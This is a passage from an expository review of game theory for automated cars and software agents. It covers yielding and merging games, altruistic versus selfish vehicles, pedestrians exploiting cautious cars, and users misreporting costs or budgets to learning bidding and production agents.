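These two studies suggest that a dial from "calm" to "assertive" combines how small a gap the car will take with how readily it opens a gap for someone else, which are different behaviours. A profile that made a car hesitate on the ramp without making it more generous on the motorway would feel calm to its passengers but hold up the drivers queueing behind. Users also have much more reason to correct excessive timidity than to choose generosity, because taking smaller gaps benefits them, at least in travel time, while they lose a little each time their car makes room on the motorway.

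### Altruistic cars at a bottleneck

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) is a more theoretical study of how many generous cars it takes to make a difference. The setting is a stretch of motorway where an on-ramp is closely followed by an off-ramp, so cars entering and leaving have to cross each other's paths. Drivers in the lane nearest the ramps who want to go straight on can either stay and put up with the crossing traffic or move to the next lane.

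Selfish drivers compare their own delay in the two lanes and keep switching until the lanes are equally slow. Too many move over, because they ignore the delay they cause in the other lane. Cars leaving the motorway must cross out of that lane in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues fitted their model to SUMO simulations, conflicts between these crossing cars caused about three times as much delay as an ordinary merge.

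The researchers then replaced some of the drivers who faced this choice with altruistic automated cars, which chose whatever minimised total delay. In their example, about 60 per cent of drivers would stay in the lane if all were selfish, but the best share for society was about 70 per cent. The table uses these rounded figures and assumes that altruistic cars stay in the lane as long as this does not increase total delay.

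| Altruistic cars | Altruistic cars that stay | Selfish drivers who stay | Total that stay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% | Unchanged |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | Unchanged |
| 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% | Unchanged |
| 65% | 65% | 0% | 65% | Lower |
| 70% | 70% | 0% | 70% | Lowest |
| 90% | 70% | 0% | 70% | Lowest |

For every altruistic car that stays, a selfish driver who would have stayed moves over, so additional altruistic cars change the total only when no selfish drivers remain in the lane. Wang and colleagues describe the selfish drivers as exploiting the altruistic cars below the 60 per cent mark. In their model, however, the two lanes remain equally slow up to that point, so the selfish drivers who leave gain no advantage over the altruistic cars that stay.

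Altruistic cars reduce the total delay only when they make up more than 60 per cent of traffic. At that point, their lane also becomes slower than the other one, which only selfish drivers use. Once the altruistic share passes 70 per cent, some altruistic cars can move into the faster lane too, and the group's disadvantage begins to shrink.

The researchers also tried cars with different degrees of altruism, set by social value angles, which is closer to a setting that each owner adjusts. As the share of automated cars rose, the total delay fell in steps, with long flat stretches in between. In one comparison, it began to fall at an automated share of about 65 per cent with a single type of car and driver, but only at about 75 per cent with several types of each. Partly altruistic cars never reduced the delay as much as fully altruistic ones did.

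The percentages refer only to through traffic in one lane, and they would differ at another junction. Wang and colleagues also warn that their cost formulas suit flowing traffic better than long queues. The mechanism, however, can arise wherever selfish drivers are free to move into the space that generous ones leave.

Suppose that, in this model, 65 per cent of the cars are altruistic and each owner can turn the altruism off. An owner who does so can always use the faster lane, so owners who care only about their own time will keep turning it off until the share falls back to 60 per cent, where the benefit disappears. Unlike in the stag hunt over automated cars, a temporary subsidy would not help for long, because altruism starts to slow its owner down at the same point where it starts to help everyone else.

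## Who yields when two parties want the same space

When two cars reach the same gap at once, or a pedestrian steps out in front of a car, each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. This is usually a game of chicken, because a clash is worse for both sides than waiting. A side known for insisting will often get the space without a clash, while one known for giving way will often have to wait. An individual user's setting seldom creates such a reputation, because the other side usually cannot see the setting.

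### A commitment others can see

In the one-slot example with severe clashes, a driver who is certain the other car will insist loses 6 seconds by insisting and nothing by yielding, so the driver yields and the other car gets the full 4 seconds. As with Schelling's house buyer, a commitment to insist works only if the other side knows about it.

A hidden setting has no such effect. Suppose a quarter of users insist, and one more user secretly switches from yielding to insisting. That user still gains 1.5 seconds on average, because both settings produce the same average gain with this mix. But a quarter of that user's encounters now end in a clash, up from none, and the people that user meets do 4 seconds worse on average.

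Even a visible commitment to insist helps only while few people have one. If every user could display an unbreakable commitment, two cars displaying it would clash just as two cars that insist do now. Choosing whether to display it would then be another game of chicken.

Other people can learn about a car's setting from a sign on the car, the way it moves, or experience with the same model. Experience teaches them how the model generally behaves, not which setting one owner chose. It can also teach them that a car always yields. Braking for every obstacle is a very firm commitment to yield, but it benefits whoever gets in the car's way.

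### A car that never risks contact

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this problem as a series of small games called *sequential chicken*. A car and a pedestrian, or two cars, approach the same crossing point along two lines of squares. There are no signs or signals, and neither side can steer around the other.

On each turn, both sides choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two squares (fast). Arriving later costs time, and a collision costs both of them far more. If both start ten squares away, their choices lead to these distances from the crossing point, with the car's distance first:

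| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | 9 and 9 | 9 and 8 |
| Car fast | 8 and 9 | 8 and 8 |

The solution works backwards from the end, where the payoffs for passing first, passing second and colliding are known. These payoffs determine the best choices one turn earlier, and those choices determine what each position is worth to both sides. Repeating this step gives a best strategy for every pair of distances.

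Once one side has slowed and the other has not, the conflict is over: both go fast from then on, and the one in front passes first. While they are level, each chooses at random whether to slow down, because a pedestrian who knew that the car would slow down would go fast. The chance of slowing is small at a distance and rises towards one half near the crossing point, where it is bad if both slow down or both go fast.

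If both sides tossed fair coins, they would have a 1 in 2 chance of staying level on each turn, and a 1 in 64 chance of still being on course to collide after six turns. More turns make this chance smaller but never zero. Fox and colleagues found that the best strategies for both sides always include some chance of a collision.

If the car always yields, the pedestrian's best strategy is to go fast every time. On a busy street, the car may then hardly move, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes something similar in trials of an automated minibus in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, and some pedestrians did so for fun.

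Pedestrians have more to lose from a collision than people in cars. When the model includes this difference, the side with less to lose goes first more often. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) points out that a driver who values time highly may therefore have a reason to buy a heavy car. If other drivers respond by buying heavier cars, the result is an arms race, which the paper suggests a tax could reduce.

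A car that occasionally hits people on purpose would be unacceptable, and Camara and Fox warn that the law might treat such a collision as premeditated. The model also works with milder penalties that the car imposes more often. Camara and Fox mention sounding a horn, spraying water and driving uncomfortably close, but it is unclear whether the law would allow a car to deliberately impose even small harms on the public.

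### The model with real people

Camara and Fox review laboratory tests in which people walking towards each other acted as if a collision were only as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, people facing a simulated car would accept almost any delay to avoid a collision. The difference suggests that experiments without a believable danger make people look bolder than they are.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, then tested the model on a real one-passenger vehicle. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of it. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps. The vehicle used the sequential chicken model to choose between full and half speed, with a collision counted as being as bad as losing 100 seconds.

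Pedestrians were more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. They went first in 57 per cent of the recorded moments of conflict. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the pedestrian yielded. This pushed the results towards an even split, so the figure is not a good guide to who would go first on a street.

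The pedestrians' behaviour fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. They knew that an operator in the vehicle could stop it at any time, and the operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Three incidents are not many, but they show how people can become more aggressive when they trust a vehicle to stop.

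### Pedestrian priority on slow streets

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to predict what happens when most cars are this cautious. Today, pedestrians often wait even when they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or inattentive. If they could rely on every car to notice them and obey the law, they could cross almost at will. Millard-Ball expects this to slow cars in dense city centres and lead some people to walk or cycle instead.

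The argument depends on the car having room to brake. A car that travels at 20 mph, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to clear a car 2 metres wide, and the car covers about 13 metres in that time. Someone who steps out between 9 and 13 metres ahead is safe only if the car brakes. Camara and Fox call this band the *trust zone*.

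At 30 mph, the zone shrinks to between about 18 and 19 metres from the car. A pedestrian who steps out any closer will be hit however cautiously the car is programmed, and one who steps out further away can cross without the car braking. Cautious programming therefore gives pedestrians who keep walking priority mainly on slow streets, though someone who stands in the road can hold up a cautious car at higher speeds too.

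Millard-Ball sees potential benefits as well as problems in pedestrian priority. City planners could fence off the pavements to keep cars moving, or they could create more streets for walking and move drop-off points to the edge of commercial districts. A more assertive car would save its passengers time partly by making pedestrians wait longer.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball warns that automated cars might also exploit each other by cutting in, since each could count on the other to brake, and that this could make congestion worse.

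### What an aggressiveness index changes

Merging is different because both vehicles are moving quickly and the ramp soon ends. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) gives each driver an aggressiveness index q, from 0 (completely cautious) through 0.5 (normal) to 1 (completely aggressive).

Their model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The merging car is the leader. For each of its options, it works out how the car on the motorway would best respond, then picks the option that leaves it best off. Moving first is a form of commitment, since the follower has to respond to a decision already made.

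Drivers in the model like open road ahead and dislike merging too close in front of another car. For a merging driver, the second cost is

distance needed to change lanes + closing speed × T − distance to the car behind

where T is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. A higher index shortens T. Suppose a lane change needs 10 metres, and the car behind is 20 metres back and closing at 5 metres per second. A cautious driver who looks 3 seconds ahead counts a cost of 10 + 15 − 20 = 5. An aggressive driver who looks only 1 second ahead gets 10 + 5 − 20 = −5 and sees no obstacle to merging. The gap is the same, but the aggressive driver ignores most of what will happen to it.

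A higher index also allows sharper acceleration and steering. In one simulation, a car came down the ramp at 70 km/h while traffic on the motorway moved at 80 km/h. It merged ahead of the nearest car when q was 0.5 or 1, and sooner at 1, but slowed down and merged behind the next car back when q was 0.

When the motorway car was very cautious, a normal merging car disturbed it least. It slowed down considerably for very cautious merging cars, because it waited for them, and for very aggressive ones, because it had to brake. The effect on traffic therefore does not simply grow with the index. An aggressive motorway car usually went ahead and forced the merging car to fit in behind, so it lost little speed, although it sometimes changed lanes.

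These simulations suggest that a middle setting often works best for others. They do not cover dense traffic, where there may be no second gap to use.

### Who merges first in a simulator

In the Stackelberg model, the researchers decide who leads. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, studied how two people decide this themselves. The drivers in each of nine pairs sat in the same room but could not see each other, and they watched both cars from above on a screen. They controlled only the gas and brake pedals. The researchers told them to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and explained that neither car had the right of way. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds.

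Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times each, for 990 merges. If neither driver had changed speed, every merge would have ended in a collision, but only 28 did.

When neither car had an advantage, each side went first about half the time. In five of the other ten conditions, the same side went first in every collision-free merge, whichever pair was driving. In the remaining five, one side usually or nearly always went first. A car on course to reach the merge point ahead tended to go first, but higher speed alone did not help. Drivers took longest to resolve the conflict when the cars were exactly level.

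The experiment probably makes merging look more orderly than it is, because Siebinga and colleagues mostly avoided starting positions where they expected a close contest, and the drivers had no reason to hurry. Still, the result suggests that a car's position matters more than its driver's determination. An assertive setting may therefore work best by getting the car ahead early, where the other driver can see it, because insisting at the last moment may be too late to influence them.

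### How people treat cautious machines

Many people seem more willing to take advantage of a machine than of a person. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea, who reported a greater intention to bully automated cars than human-driven ones. Men, younger people and Chinese drivers reported a greater intention to drive aggressively. The survey measured only intentions, and people may be more cautious on the road than their answers suggest.

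*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which participants played economic games with either a person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people but were less willing to cooperate in return, so distrust does not explain why they treated the AI agents differently. Deroy, the study's senior author, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that automated cars would create their own traffic jams at the side of the road if nobody let them in.

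This behaviour is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States. In one game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperation rates were:

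| Country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Japan | 41–42 per cent | 41–42 per cent |

The American participants felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, while the Japanese participants felt much the same about both. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though perhaps less. If a carmaker sets one level of assertiveness for the whole world, people may therefore treat its cars very differently in different countries.

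These games measure guilt better than fear, since nobody in them risks a collision. *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024) is an online survey that comes closer to real driving. It gave drivers scenarios that varied the other vehicle's style, whether it was automated, and how much time there was to decide. Drivers cooperated less with conservative vehicles than with aggressive ones, and this effect was pronounced with automated vehicles and in games of chicken. Automation by itself mattered less, and only drivers whose own style was moderate cooperated less with automated vehicles overall.

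A driving-simulator study by Zhang, Wu and Mubbala, *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, also found that people were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars. When the cars were travelling side by side, people facing an aggressive automated car behaved more passively, which may let that car take the gap, but they also made riskier manoeuvres, with less time left before a possible collision.

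Automatic braking made people give way more often in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado and Christakis, 2023), in which 150 pairs drove robotic vehicles remotely in a coordination game. This is evidence against the possibility, raised by the one-slot arithmetic, that more people insist when clashes do less harm, although remote drivers do not risk injury themselves. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025), 120 pairs played a game of chicken. They returned favours more when the vehicles were physically real, but AI assistance made them more self-centred.

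### A car that tests the other driver

A car can also avoid exploitation without a fixed aggressive setting. The planner in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* estimates how much the driver behind a gap cares about speed rather than comfort, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with an estimate in the middle of the scale, speeds the car up slightly as a test, and compares the driver's reaction with the one it predicted. If the two don't match, the planner rules out part of the scale and repeats the process with a better estimate.

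In one simulation, the merging car accelerated about two seconds after the start. Half a second later, the car behind the gap accelerated too, to keep it out. The merging car's planner revised its estimate, and the car merged in front of the next car back, whose driver was more cautious. When the researchers made the first driver cautious, the merging car moved in ahead of that driver. When every driver was aggressive, the merging car kept slowing down until it found a place.

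In 100 tests, the planner caused no collisions, while three other planners collided in 0, 1 and 6 per cent of cases. The researchers measured the effect on traffic using one main-road car, which ended up travelling at 9.1 metres per second, compared with 7.9 to 8.8 under the other planners. But the simulated drivers followed fixed rules and did not learn from earlier encounters.

Real drivers might learn that an adaptive car merges in front of whoever seems most likely to give way. Cautious drivers would then let in most of the merging cars, and some might start closing gaps to look aggressive. The adaptive car protects its user from exploitation, but it may do so by exploiting the most considerate person nearby.

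### Whether owners need an aggressive setting

The one-slot example suggests that owners don't need a way to make their cars more aggressive. Suppose a car model is known for always yielding, so other drivers always push in front of it. If one owner secretly switches to insisting, the others will still push in, and that owner will lose 6 seconds per encounter instead of 0. Other drivers have a reason to stop pushing in only when more than a quarter of the model's cars insist.

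An owner who was the first to make their car more assertive would lose out, but the manufacturer can change every car at once. Suppose it makes the cars insist in 30 per cent of contests. Once other drivers learn this, they yield, because yielding gains them an average of 1.4 seconds and pushing in only 1.0. The automated cars then gain an average of 2.6 seconds instead of 0, without any clashes. A fleet-wide default, like the change Waymo made in 2025, can therefore build a reputation for insisting that no single owner could build alone.

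The new default divides the time differently, but the combined payoff is still 4 seconds per encounter, as it was when the automated cars always yielded. It may also cause clashes while other drivers adjust to it. The threat of a clash is much harder to justify with pedestrians, and a signal or a marked crossing can settle who goes first without that threat.

Another option is to make automated cars harder to recognise. In the example, a car that always yields gets nothing if everyone can identify it and push in. If it looks like any other car in traffic where a quarter of cars insist, it averages 1.5 seconds, the same as everyone else. Volvo announced in 2016 that it planned to leave its first automated cars unmarked to avoid aggressive behaviour by other drivers. Chung and colleagues cite some evidence that recognition matters from field experiments, in which people following an automated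 car drove differently only when they could identify it by sight.

Hiding the automation has drawbacks. A pedestrian who tries to make eye contact with the person in the driver's seat needs to know whether that person is driving. Hiding it is also impractical for robotaxis with visible roof sensors, and it does not help when people can predict a car's behavior from its model alone.

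## Bidding and production agents whose users misstate their own preferences

A hidden setting does little for a driver who meets a stranger at a ramp, but software agents often meet the same rivals thousands of times. If one agent keeps acting aggressively, the others adapt to it, even if their owners never learn why. Users can therefore gain by making an agent more assertive, and they can do this without a dedicated control by entering false costs, values or budgets. They can do the same with any private figure they give an agent, such as the most they would pay for blockchain space or the lowest price a language model may accept when it haggles.

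### How a learning agent can be misled by its owner

In the model by Kolumbus and Nisan, each user enters a value, such as a production cost, into a learning agent. The agents play the same game over many rounds, and each observes the others' actions. An agent tries to maximise its user's payoff calculated from the entered value, but the user's actual payoff depends on the true value. The settings game is "manipulation-free" if no user gains by entering a false value when everyone else enters the true one.

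The agents in this model minimise *regret*, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action every round. Suppose an agent sets the price at a lemonade stall and earns $300 over 100 days, but would have earned $340 by charging the best single price, $2, every day. Its regret is $40, or 40 cents a day. An agent is regret-minimising if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

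One common method, called *multiplicative weights*, gives every possible action a weight and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it raises the weights of the actions that would have done well. Over time, the agent mostly picks actions with a good record.

The user of such an agent can sometimes do better by giving it a false figure than by telling it the truth. Regret compares actions as if the rivals would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did. But the rivals' agents are learning too, and a user who foresees how they will respond to the agent's behaviour can sometimes choose a false figure that exploits their response.

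### Two firms that understate their costs

Kolumbus and Nisan's main example is a market with two firms, each of which has an agent that decides how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. The firms report costs x₁ and x₂ to their agents, truthfully or not. In this game, the agents' average behaviour approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs, in which the first firm produces

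(1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

and the second firm's output follows the same formula with the reports swapped. A lower reported cost makes a firm's own agent produce more and the rival's agent produce less. The reported cost therefore works as an assertiveness setting.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
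| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

In the second row, only the first firm lies. If the rival kept producing 1/6, the extra output would push the price down to 7/12 and the liar's profit would fall from 1/36 to 1/48. But the rival's agent cuts its output to 1/8, which raises the price and lifts the liar's profit to 1/32. The outcome is the same as if the first firm were the leader in a Stackelberg game.

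The lie has to be moderate to raise the first firm's profit. Against an honest rival, a report of 1/4 would earn the firm 1/36, the same as an honest report, and a lower report would earn less.

To find the best report in general, note that the price is (1 + x₁ + x₂)/3. The first firm's true profit is its output times the price minus 1/2, or

(1 + x₂ − 2x₁)(x₁ + x₂ − 1/2)/9

This is highest when 2 − 4x₁ − x₂ = 0, so the best report is

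x₁ = 1/2 − x₂/4

Suppose both firms start by reporting honestly, then repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's last report. Their reports go from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, and settle at 0.4. Each change is a quarter the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, because when one firm reports more aggressively, the other's best reply is to report slightly less aggressively.

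When both firms report a cost of 2/5, each earns 1/50, which is 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. If they could report only 1/2 or 2/5, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, since 2/5 earns more whatever the rival reports. However, each firm has a reason to understate its cost even when its rival is honest, and its best understatement is smaller when its rival also understates, so this is not an arms race.

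False reports raise total output from 1/3 to 2/5, and the buyers' surplus (the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay) rises from about 0.056 to 0.080. This gain of 0.024 exceeds the firms' combined loss of about 0.016. A rule against false reports would therefore help the firms but hurt their buyers.

A firm with much lower costs than its rival can even earn more by understating them to its agent. Suppose the first firm's true cost is 0.3 and the second's is 0.6. With honest reports, the first earns 0.111 and the second still sells a little. If the first reports 0.2, its agent produces so much that the price falls to 0.6, which is the second firm's cost, and that firm's agent stops producing. The first firm then earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan show that whenever a firm drives its rival out this way, the price falls and the remaining firm earns at least as much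 as before.

### Aggressive managers and soft ones

Economists found similar incentives long before learning agents existed, in the models of owners and managers mentioned earlier. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that firms that aim for maximum profit don't necessarily earn the most. In his example, a monopolist faces a possible newcomer who would enter only if the monopolist's managers were not going to fight. Once the newcomer has entered, fighting costs the monopolist more than making room, so managers who care only about profit would make room. The newcomer knows this and enters. If the managers are known to enjoy a fight, the newcomer stays away and the monopolist keeps its profits.

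*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses what happens when the owners of competing firms all choose incentives for their managers. When firms compete in quantities, owners pay managers more for extra output than it adds to profit. This can have the same effect as reporting a falsely low cost. A manager paid 80 per cent on profit and 20 per cent on sales revenue counts only 80 per cent of production costs, so a true cost of 1/2 is treated as 2/5.

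When firms sell similar but not identical goods and compete on price, the result reverses, and owners pay managers less than the extra profit from a sale. An example with learning agents shows why. Suppose each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Each unit again costs 1/2, and the agents settle on the equilibrium prices for the reported costs. A user's best lie is then to overstate the cost.

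| Reported costs | Prices | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (honest) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.250 and 0.250 |
| 0.57 and 0.50 | 1.04 and 1.01 | 0.251 and 0.259 |
| 0.57 and 0.57 | 1.05 and 1.05 | 0.260 and 0.260 |

When agents choose quantities, users do best by overstating how aggressive they are, because quantities are strategic substitutes and an aggressive agent makes the rival's agent produce less. When agents choose prices, users do best by understating it, because prices are strategic complements and an agent that sets a higher price leads the rival's agent to raise its price too.

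In the price example, the firm that lies alone gains only about 0.001, while its honest rival gains 0.009. When both firms lie, both gain and buyers pay higher prices. The users' interests conflict with the public's in both examples. Aggressive settings hurt the firms and help buyers when firms compete in quantities, while soft settings help the firms and hurt buyers when they compete on price.

Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are unsure what costs will be, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

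A manager's taste for fighting deters a newcomer only if the newcomer knows about it, but a user's false cost report to a learning agent can work even if it stays secret, because the rival's agent responds to the output it sees, not to the report. The rival's agent needs many rounds to learn, so the method does not suit a single encounter such as a merge.

### Games where lies help both users, or change nothing

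Misreporting does not always hurt users as a group. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, the first user's agent chooses between "up" and "down", and the second user's agent chooses between "left" and "right". Down always gives the first user one more point than up. The first user also gets two more points when the second agent plays right, but right is the second agent's best choice only if the first agent plays up often enough.

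With honest reports, the first agent learns to play "down", the second responds with "left", and the first user gets 2 points a round. If the first user exaggerates how good "up" is, the first agent starts playing "up" half the time, and the second agent moves towards "right". With a large enough exaggeration, the first user's average approaches 3.5 points a round.

The second user can then gain from a false report too. In the near-equilibrium that follows, the agents almost always play up and right, and the users get close to 3 and 4 points respectively, which is more than each got when both reported honestly. The first user loses a point when their agent plays up but gains two because the second agent responds by playing right. An agent given the first user's true preferences would not reach this outcome, because down is better for that user in any single round.

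In a third type of game, one user does better when the agents' choices match and the other when they differ, as with a goalkeeper and a penalty taker who each pick a side. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in all two-by-two games of this type, users get the same payoffs at equilibrium as they would from honest reports. An equilibrium here is a pair of reports that neither user can gain by changing alone. In their example, the honest payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3. The first user can raise their payoff to 1/3 by lying while the other reports honestly, and one pair of lies would benefit both users, but that pair is not an equilibrium.

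### Auctions that stop rewarding honesty

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly has no reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid, so people bid less than the item is worth to them.

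Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that when learning agents bid for users, the users should report their true values in first-price auctions but have reasons to lie in second-price ones. This reverses the standard result for people who bid directly.

In a simulation of a long series of second-price auctions, two agents bid for users who reported values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, the second agent earned nothing whatever it bid, so it had no reason to raise its low bids, and its bids stayed scattered between 0 and 0.5. The first agent won nearly every auction and paid about 0.27 on average, compared with the textbook price of 0.5.

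If the first user's true value is only 0.4 and the rival's is 0.5, the first user loses every auction by reporting honestly, but wins nearly all of them by reporting 1. The price is then about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 each time. The item goes to the user who values it less, much as a gap in traffic goes to the driver who chose the Mad Max setting.

If the rival reports a modest value, the winner does best by reporting as high a value as possible, because the winning agent then makes fewer low bids early on, and the losing agent has fewer chances to learn that higher bids do better. But exaggerating is risky if the rival does it too. If the second user reports 0.9, the losing agent's bids range up to 0.9 and average at least about 0.45. A user who values the item at 0.4 and wins by reporting 1 then loses money on average, and would do better to report a low value and lose. The users'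 choice resembles the game of chicken, and Kolumbus and Nisan found a set of possible equilibria with no natural way to predict which one users would reach.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent has a reason to keep trying lower bids, since it pays what it bids. Whenever it goes too low, the other agent wins and learns to bid higher. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that for a large class of learning methods, if the bids settle into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other user's value. For the users, this is the same outcome as a second-price auction in which everyone bids honestly. Because the agents already lower the bids, users gain nothing by understating their values.

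The seller can lose heavily when users lie. In one simulation, two users with equal values competed in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, the better of which got twice as many clicks. In the equilibrium of the settings game, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates their value somewhat. The seller then gets 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 31 per cent when both users are honest. The effect is much like collusion between the users, even though the agents have no instruction to cooperate.

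### How much depends on the agent

These results depend on details few users would know, such as how fast each agent learns. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, extended the second-price result to a wider class of auctions in which honest bidding is normally best. The losing agent keeps underbidding if the winning agent learns at least as fast. If the losing agent learns faster, it learns to bid its user's full value in many of these auctions, including the second-price auction.

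How long the values stay the same also matters. If each user's value changes from one auction to the next, both agents win sometimes and get the feedback they need. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that stable values are realistic for online advertising, where many auctions take place every second and an advertiser's value may not change for a day or a week.

As a remedy, they also propose that sellers add some randomness so that the lower bidder occasionally wins. The losing agent then learns to bid honestly. This costs the seller a little, because the item sometimes goes to someone who values it less. If the seller has to use the same rules throughout T auctions, the revenue lost compared with honest second-price bidding grows roughly as T^(3/4). Starting with a randomised auction and later switching to an ordinary second-price auction can reduce this to roughly √T. For a million auctions,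 these figures are about 32,000 and 1,000, before constant factors.

Users in first-price auctions can also gain by misreporting their values to their bidding agents. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives an example in which the seller lowers the minimum price from 1/4 to 1/8 partway through. A common type of learning agent finds the best bid for low values but fails to use what it learned when bidding for higher ones, so its user can gain by misreporting. With a redesigned agent that applies what it learns at one value to others, the user does best by reporting honestly. This suggests that better software could remove some of the reasons to misreport without any change to the auction.

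The reversal between the two auctions disappears with a simpler agent. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, considers an agent that bids whatever value its user reports and does not learn. The user should report honestly in a second-price auction but understate the value in a first-price auction, where an honest report earns nothing because the user pays the item's full value. For example, if the highest rival bid in a first-price auction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a user who values the item at 0.8 should report 0.4, which earns 0.16 on average.

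Dube shows that, in general, the most a user can gain by lying is how much more they value the best action they could have steered the agent to than the action it takes when they are honest. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the honest user's agent already takes that best action. This test is useful, but it takes the other agents' behaviour as given. In the two-firm example, an honest agent's output is already the best reply to its rival's output, so by this test the user would gain nothing by lying. The user does gain, but only through the rival's response.

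### An advertiser who halves its budget

Advertisers are the most prominent users of such agents. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes automated bidding as the most common way to manage campaigns in modern ad markets. Instead of bidding on each search, an advertiser gives the agent a budget or a target. According to *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), typical targets are a cost per sale (or other desired action) and a return on ad spending.

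*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) models agents that each get their advertiser as much value as they can within a stated budget or target cost. It finds that advertisers can gain by misstating either limit, in both first-price and second-price auctions.

In their simplest example, the platform sells four searches to two advertisers in second-price auctions. The first advertiser's true budget is 20 and the second's is 49.

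| Search | Value to first advertiser | Value to second advertiser | Winner if both are honest | Winner if the first reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | First | First |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | First | First |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | Second | First |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | Second | Second |

When the first advertiser reports only half its budget, it wins searches worth 72.1 instead of 42.1, and its spending falls from about 19 to 10. The second advertiser loses search 3, and the platform's revenue drops from about 54 to 30.

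Each agent bids the same fraction of its advertiser's value on every search. With honest budgets, the first agent bids 70 per cent of value and the second 91 per cent. At those prices, searches 1 and 2 cost the first advertiser about 19. An agent with a budget of 10 cannot afford them, which rules out the honest outcome. In the only remaining outcome, the first agent bids full value and the second about 22 per cent.

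Because the first agent bids higher, searches 3 and 4 would together cost the second advertiser 50, just over its budget, so it gets only search 4. The second advertiser's low bids then let the first advertiser buy the other three searches for 10.

The first agent never wins search 4, but its bid there uses up 20 of its rival's budget. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) traces the problem to this link between auctions. In a single second-price auction, honest bidding is the best policy because rivals' bids set the winner's price. But automated bidders adjust their bids to their overall results, so raising a rival's price in one auction can weaken its bids in another.

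Alimohammadi and colleagues found that advertisers have little reason to lie when they value the same searches in similar proportions, because competition is then intense everywhere. They also found that honesty is best in first-price auctions if every agent has to bid the same fraction of value on each search. But that rule makes agents bid less well than they could, and an advertiser might get around it by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

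### Does a lie beat honesty, or only bad luck?

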